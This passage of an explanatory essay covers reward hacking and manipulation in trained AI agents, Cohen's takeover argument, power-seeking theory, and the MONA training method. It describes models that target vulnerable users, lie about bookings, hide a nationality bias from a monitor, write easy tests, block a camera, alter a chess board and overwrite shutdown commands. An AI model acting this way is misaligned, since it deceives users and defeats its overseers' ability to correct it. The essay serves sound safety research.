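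Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user seemed to want encouragement. In a trip-booking task, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the therapy test more realistic by having only 2% of users do so. The model learned to recognize these users from background details and gave harmful advice only to them. Targeting increases reward even when it barely changes the average rating. Suppose everyone rates honest replies 0.70, while the susceptible 2% rate harmful ones 0.90 and everyone else rates them 0.10. The average rating would be 0.12 if all users got harmful advice, 0.70 if all got honest advice, and 0.704 with targeting.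 A company that looked only at average ratings would see a tiny improvement but not its cause.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better. After this filtering, the model in the booking task stopped lying about bookings but tried instead to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

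Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective, but their results don't show this. The feedback was also entirely simulated, though they argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly give such feedback, and that this would be enough for training to produce harmful behaviour.

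Later tests support the view that the reward matters at least as much as the horizon. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on conversations with simulated patients, using up to four of its replies at a time. Its score from a reward model that predicts human preferences kept rising, but its results on a separate evaluation improved and then declined. Training on single replies had produced the same pattern and some of the same tricks, such as packing several questions into one message.

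A company can also cause manipulation through its instructions to a model, without any training. *CogManip* (2026) gave models goals such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 relied more on emotional control under these goals and less under benign instructions.

Finding out whether such tactics work requires tests on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or decisions. A safety test needs both measures, because how often a model manipulates might not show how much it affects people.

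### A proposal to ban the most capable long-term planners

The systems in these experiments are far too weak to escape human control. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, is about future systems that could escape it. The article defines a *long-term planning agent* as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is agents trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

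Cohen explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, drawing on an earlier technical paper:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world and testing them.
2. It gathers information whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost.
3. It can't rule out in advance that interfering with the process that delivers its reward would bring high reward, and it can experiment with this cheaply.
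4. If it has a way to seize control of that process, doing so brings more reward than the task its designers intended.
5. People might still interrupt the reward, so the agent keeps using resources to make interruption less likely. Cohen believes this would probably lead to human extinction as a side effect.

Suppose a broadband company rewards its agent for each renewal recorded in its customer database. A capable enough agent could get more reward by editing the database than by pleasing customers. It would then gain by stopping staff from correcting the records or switching it off.

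Ordinary safety testing can't settle whether an agent would do this. Giving the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous because it might escape. Testers can safely offer a fake chance instead, but an agent that recognizes the test has every reason to behave well until its release. Cohen warns that tricking agents in this way could work for years and then fail as soon as one recognizes the trick.

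The proposed rule would therefore stop developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability. According to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, the article also calls for strict controls on the resources needed to build them. The proposal includes mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and estimate how much computing power it takes to train an agent that has them. Treaties or export controls could extend the rule to other countries. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, and governments could relax the ban once researchers know how to make long-term planners safe.

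Cohen concedes that the ban would also stop some harmless and even "magnificent" agents, because nobody can yet tell them from the dangerous ones. The exemption for imitators has also become less useful. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose abilities came mainly from imitating human text, but training agents by reinforcement has since become routine.

The proposal would not restrict most of the systems that companies train for retention. Kuaishou's recommender looks about 20 sessions ahead, but it can only set eight weights. A future sales agent that could write software, spend money and manage its own records would be harder to classify.

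### Power and the discount factor

Step 5 of Cohen's argument relies on a broader idea called *instrumental convergence*: whatever an agent's final goal, some things, such as resources and staying switched on, help to achieve it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

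power = (1−γ)/γ × average of (best possible return − current reward)

Subtracting the current reward removes the part the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per period. Suppose each situation has a random reward between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one situation forever, so its power is ½. An agent that can choose the better of two situations and stay there has a power of ⅔, and one that can choose the best of nine has a power of 0.9.

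The same reasoning explains why most goals favour avoiding shutdown. If an agent can end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being shut down, and the rewards for each situation are random and independent, shutdown is best for only one goal in ten. This comparison applies at γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. An agent with γ = 0 has no general reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown is as likely as any other option to offer the highest next reward.

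Between these extremes, whether an agent gains by resisting shutdown depends on how much reward it must give up to do so. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per period while it runs and must give up 10 now to resist. Its future rewards are worth γ/(1−γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 19 at γ = 0.95, so only the agent with the longer horizon gains by resisting.

Turner and colleagues prove their main result about avoiding shutdown only for γ = 1. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal for every γ, but only in environments with strict symmetries. The theorems describe optimal policies in fully observable, finite environments, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Counting possible goals is also weak evidence of which goals agents will have, because developers don't choose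 rewards at random.

Philosophers have since questioned how much these theorems show. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish a claim strong enough to show that AI threatens human existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that the theorems assume agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards. In many situations, no option clearly gives more power than the others, so a tendency to seek power predicts little. It predicts more when an agent has a chance to gain almost complete power. Cohen and colleagues worry about that situation, so this criticism weakens their case less than Thorstad's does.

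Some existing models resist control in tests, but these tests provide little evidence about the effect of longer planning horizons. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper that compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes two of them. Agents playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. Models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Neither test compares agents with different discount factors.

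### Whether the horizon is the right thing to restrict

A ban on long-term planning needs a cutoff, and the discount factor γ has no natural one. γ also doesn't fully describe how a language model values the future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a reward after t months has weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, a reward five years away keeps 25% of its weight, whereas a constant discount factor that matches this curve in the first month would leave it only about 5%. Hypothetical choices about money may not predict what a model does as an agent, but they suggest that a regulator couldn't determine a model's horizon from its training code.

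One alternative is to regulate what an agent can do without supervision, as Osogami (2025) proposes in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*. This would be easier to check than a planning horizon, although a short series of actions can also do lasting harm. Cohen would draw the line by capability, using computing power as an admittedly crude measure. That seems workable for a ban on the most powerful systems, but it gives little guidance to a company choosing between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 for its sales agent.

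A broad ban would also rule out useful work. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that language models fail at long tasks because they reason one step at a time instead of planning. It argues that reliable agents need explicit planning. The models that lost restaurant customers by under-ordering would probably have served them better with more foresight. But the paper also warns that better planning could help agents exploit flaws in their reward or pursue harmful long-term aims. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximises only the rewards it receives before the door opens, though this isolation would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

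Cohen's argument also assumes that an advanced agent will try to maximize its reward, but a trained agent may pursue something else. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would increase reward, *revealed* if the training method would teach that behaviour to a capable enough learner, and *pursued* only if the learner adopts it. Proofs about optimal policies show that an incentive to seek power is present, but not that a trained agent will pursue it.

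This objection is weaker when applied to the manipulation of customers. The model that targeted susceptible users didn't need reward as its goal, because training strengthened whichever of its varied replies users liked. When Williams and colleagues had such a model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, but users suffer the same harm whatever the model's aim.

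Restricting the horizon would also leave the harm done by short-sighted systems in place, and could make some of it worse. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it because it loses users' trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Anderson and colleagues describe a chatbot user whose late-night speculation grew into days of continuous conversation while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated, which they blame on training for immediate approval.

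As with the add-on, a longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Bob's conversion never lowers it, because he clicks more afterwards, and he would appear in retention figures as a loyal user.

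## MONA: short-sighted training with farsighted approval

An agent can also get its foresight from a person who knows the business. That person can judge an action's likely long-term worth when the agent takes it, and training can reward the agent based on that judgement, without crediting the action for what customers do later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose and test this method, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They aim to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. They worry most about hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a check first and benefiting from it later, because people find these hardest to detect.

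### The two objectives

Ordinary training and MONA differ in what counts when the agent chooses an action at step t:

ordinary training: maximize rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: maximize rₜ + Aₜ

Here A is the approval, an *overseer's* estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI model. Later rewards and approval do not affect how the current action is scored, so MONA amounts to setting γ to 0 and relying on the overseer to look ahead. To implement it, programmers split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run an ordinary training algorithm.

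Suppose the broadband company's agent writes a customer survey and then handles a complaint, and the company uses that survey to score how well the agent handled it. The agent can write probing questions, or vague ones that nearly everyone answers favourably. A manager slightly prefers the probing questions but doesn't realize how much the vague ones will inflate the score.

| Survey | Manager's approval | Later survey score | Total under ordinary training, γ = 1 | What MONA counts for writing the survey |
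|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing questions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Vague questions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training reinforces the vague survey, while MONA reinforces the probing one, because the inflated score arrives at the second step and affects only how the agent learns to handle complaints. The manager doesn't have to spot the trick, as long as they rate the vague survey slightly lower than the probing one. If they gave both surveys 0.6, MONA would favour neither, and the agent's choice would depend on how it behaved before training.

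Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can still gain by fooling the overseer at the current step, so MONA can't prevent sycophancy, since a flattering answer earns approval immediately. The researchers accept this because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to detect and usually less harmful than multi-step ones.

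The MONA paper also proves that if the approval for an action equals the return an expert would get by taking over after it, the trained agent, despite its short horizon, does at least as well as the expert. This is one round of policy improvement, as in Spotify's podcast system. But Spotify estimated the value of a first listen from what listeners did later, whereas MONA doesn't allow approval to depend on the results of the agent's own actions.

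### Code, loans and a camera

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but wasn't told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of these tests it passed, so the agent could score well by writing tests that were too easy. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They checked its programs with separate tests not used in training.

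In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that cash flow indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. The rewarded decision scored 1 and the other scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

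The third experiment was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. An agent that blocks the camera's view can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. The approval was calculated from how good each position was for an agent that played as intended.

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, used DeepMind's released data to calculate the table's camera figures in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

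| Experiment and measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Code: share of its own tests passed | Higher | Lower |
| Code: performance on separate tests | Lower | Higher |
| Loans: average reward for decisions | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Loans: effect of changing only the nationality | Large fall in reward | Almost none |
| Camera: games with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Camera: games played as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

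In the two language-model experiments, both methods received the same feedback, but the hacks stopped only when training no longer passed later rewards back to earlier steps. Giving an agent feedback on each step was therefore not enough to prevent them.

The loan monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1 under both methods, so it would not have warned anyone. The agent with ordinary training never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more doubtfully for applicants of one nationality, then based its decisions on that tone. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the results hardly changed. Because the approval had almost no effect, this experiment supports MONA's short-sighted training much better than its farsighted approval.

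The coding result depends partly on the grader. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) pointed out to co-author David Lindner that easy tests can be correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would not mark them down. Lindner thought the grader probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, despite its instructions, as a human reviewer might. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA also did not prevent a hack within the second step, in which the program recognized the test cases instead of solving the problem. A penalty for long programs discouraged this hack.

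In the grid game, the researchers varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. Longer horizons made hacking more common. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The range of safe horizons was wider when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A company could not use these results to choose a horizon, because it wouldn't know in advance how many steps a hack needs.

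In another test, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to play as intended. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could make better predictions by trying an action and seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting it make the loan decision, and using the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned the hack, writing summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to favour one nationality, although training still passed no reward from the second step to the first.

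The paper lists six ways of forming approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
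| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | With an accurate simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Waits for the real outcome | The incentives are the same as in ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. They also warn that ratings given after a simulated outcome, like those in the hindsight experiments with shopping assistants, can allow multi-step hacks again. But those ratings reduced false promises within a single chat, which MONA can't do. A company worried about both problems can't simply combine MONA with hindsight ratings, because the simulated outcomes that expose a false promise also make the approval depend on outcomes.

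### Approval from a learned model

The approval in the grid game came from a perfect calculation, which no company will have. Heath replaced it with two simple statistical models trained on examples of play. One predicted the probability that a move belonged to intended play, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

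The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent played as intended in only 11.9% of games and failed at the task in nearly all the others. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Training was also short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

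Heath also tested approval with random errors and with systematic errors, but left approval based on simulated outcomes to future work. The loan experiment with the frozen copy is therefore still the better evidence on approval based on simulated outcomes.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

MONA builds on a 2014 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Arbital's copy of his essay *Approval directed agents* begins with the worry that sophisticated machines pursuing their own objectives could shape the future as much as people do. Christiano proposed instead an agent that chooses each action by how highly its human operator would rate it. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay, specifies that the rating is the one the operator would give "upon reflection". He expected such an agent to keep most of the benefits of a goal-directed one while being easier to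 define and less sensitive to errors.

MONA has to use the ratings an overseer actually gives, which may be hasty or mistaken. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah still prefer this source of foresight because the reward reflects a person's prediction that an action will be useful, so the agent learns strategies that make sense to people. An agent that gets its foresight from optimizing later rewards can learn strategies that nobody understands.

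### Does approval bring the same incentives back?

Richard Ngo had already questioned this reasoning in a 2020 essay, *Arguments against myopic training*. He argued that a useful overseer has to predict where actions lead and approve those it expects to turn out well. If an overseer approves whatever it expects to lead to more berries, for example, the agent learns to gather resources and power to get berries, just as it would if each berry earned a reward.

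Ngo also showed that one can convert any approval score M into an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

reward = M(this action) − γ × M(best next action)

Suppose a manager scores a refund 8 and would score the best next action 6. With γ = 1, the equivalent reward for the refund is 8 − 6 = 2, and a farsighted agent adds the 6 back when it looks ahead. A short horizon therefore can't by itself make an agent's best policy safe.

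Defenders of short-sighted training accepted the mathematics but said it ignores how people make mistakes. They argued that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous strategy the best one, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest in the long run. With approval, a small error usually leads to only a slightly wrong action, because an overseer who sees the agent trying to seize control will disapprove. Ngo answered that a designer who can recognize such behaviour could also penalize it in an ordinary reward.

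The two sides eventually agreed that their main dispute was about how people judge actions. If people can judge an action only by imagining and rating its consequences, approval creates much the same incentives as a reward for outcomes. If they also rely on habits and rules, such as "don't mislead customers", approval contains information that a count of renewals lacks. The frozen-copy experiment supports Ngo, since approval based on outcomes restored the hack. The other experiments don't settle the dispute. In the main language-model experiments, the graders checked only narrow qualities such as correctness. The approval in the grid game did look ahead to the end of the game, but the researchers calculated it from the reward they really wanted, more exactly than a real overseer could.

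Filan put a version of Ngo's objection to Lindner. In his version, an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a bestseller and approves, without realizing that the book will sell because it is skilful propaganda. Lindner conceded that the best policy under MONA could still include such a long-term hack, but thought that training was much less likely to find it. The first steps of a hack usually look odd, and MONA doesn't reward them for what they make possible later.

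Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger is greatest when an overseer can foresee a good result but not the bad means of reaching it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the first step, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to foresee only the good result, but accepted that this could happen with a prediction market. Filan suggested another example, in which the agent sets up a company with a profit target and the overseer can tell that the company will try to make money, but not how.

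### Short-sighted training and long-term goals

An agent trained over a short horizon may still think long-term. To win approval for actions with good long-term effects, it may have to reason about those effects, and it could develop long-term aims as a result. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith expects such aims to be more likely both with long episodes and with short episodes designed to produce long-term planning.

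Hubinger's *Open Problems in Myopia* describes a truly short-sighted agent, one that imitates a person one step at a time and would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. MONA does not guarantee that an agent will be like this. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in the blog post that an agent might take a single step that commits it to a plan of its own, even though training never rewarded that.

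Both sides think an agent is unlikely to find an elaborate long-term hack by accident. Ngo concluded that designers should concentrate on preventing the intention to hack, and that a short horizon does little to prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that training should at least stop rewarding the search for hacks. Their experiments address only the second conclusion, because none tested what an agent wanted.

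### What the overseer can't foresee

Ngo's other main objection was that MONA makes agents less capable. A farsighted system can wait for the reply to an agent's email before rewarding or penalizing the email, whereas a MONA overseer has to judge it without knowing how the recipient reacted. The overseer could read the whole exchange before approving each message, but Ngo pointed out that this restores the incentive to manipulate. If a series of messages misleads the overseer into liking the result, every message in the series earns approval.

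Rohin Shah, a co-author of *MONA*, suggests a limited compromise in the discussion of the blog post. For an agent that uses a computer, the overseer could see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. The overseer would then catch simple mistakes without seeing how the whole task turns out.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA to allow abilities well beyond the overseer's,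 because people can recognize good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves, such as those in students' research proposals.

The published experiments provide little evidence about this drawback because the researchers chose tasks in which ordinary training would teach the agent to cheat. On those tasks, avoiding the cheat improved real performance. In another experiment, moved to an appendix, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents never settled on collusion and ended up bidding as they did under MONA. On a task with an accurate reward and no hack to avoid, MONA can at best match full-horizon training that works perfectly. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures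 would be intolerable.

### A manager who approves refunds

Heath suggests recommender systems as a future test of MONA. The method could also apply to the broadband company's agent. The following hypothetical example applies it with invented numbers.

A customer complains about a charge of 12 for insurance on equipment they don't own. The agent can refund the charge, refuse, or discourage the customer from leaving by misstating the cancellation terms. A manager reads the exchange and gives each reply an approval score in the same units as profit.

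| Reply | Profit now | Manager's approval | MONA total | Later profit | Farsighted total, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the charge | −12 | +20 | 8 | +25 | 13 |
| Refuse | 0 | −10 | −10 | −15 | −15 |
| Misdescribe the terms | 0 | −20 | −20 | +30 | 30 |

Training on immediate profit alone would never favour the refund. Farsighted training on profit favours the misleading reply, because the customer stays. MONA favours the refund because the manager believes it builds trust and considers the misleading reply dishonest. The agent never receives data on who renewed, so the company doesn't have to wait a long time for renewals or work out which conversation caused a cancellation.

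The source of the scores matters more than their exact size. If the manager copied them from software that accurately predicts later profit, the approvals would become 25, −15 and 30, and MONA would favour the misleading reply, as farsighted training does. A surrogate index like the *Boston Globe*'s would carry this risk if the company calculated it from how customers behaved after the agent's replies. Retention bonuses could have a similar effect by giving managers a reason to approve whatever keeps customers.

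Training without outcomes also has drawbacks. If the manager overestimates the value of refunds, the agent will keep giving them to customers who would have stayed anyway, and no later reward will correct it. Judging refunds one at a time could also miss how decisions affect each other, as the daily scores for onion orders did at the simulated wholesaler. For example, customers might learn to complain for money. The company could run separate randomized trials of its refund rules and explain the findings to managers. Training would then use some information about outcomes, but as general findings that managers can question rather than as a score for each reply.

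The company would also need far more judgements than managers could supply. Judging 10,000 replies at one minute each would take about 167 hours, so a model would have to learn to predict managers' approval. Heath's results suggest this may be the hardest part. Managers would need to keep checking samples of the agent's replies, especially those the model scored unusually high, because the agent can still learn to write messages that merely look considerate.

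Finally, the company shouldn't pick among several MONA agents by their renewal rates, because Krueger and colleagues found that such selection can bring back long-term incentives. A fair trial would randomly assign customers to a MONA agent or to one with ordinary farsighted training, then compare renewals and profit. Reviewers who didn't know which agent had written each message would check the messages for false statements.
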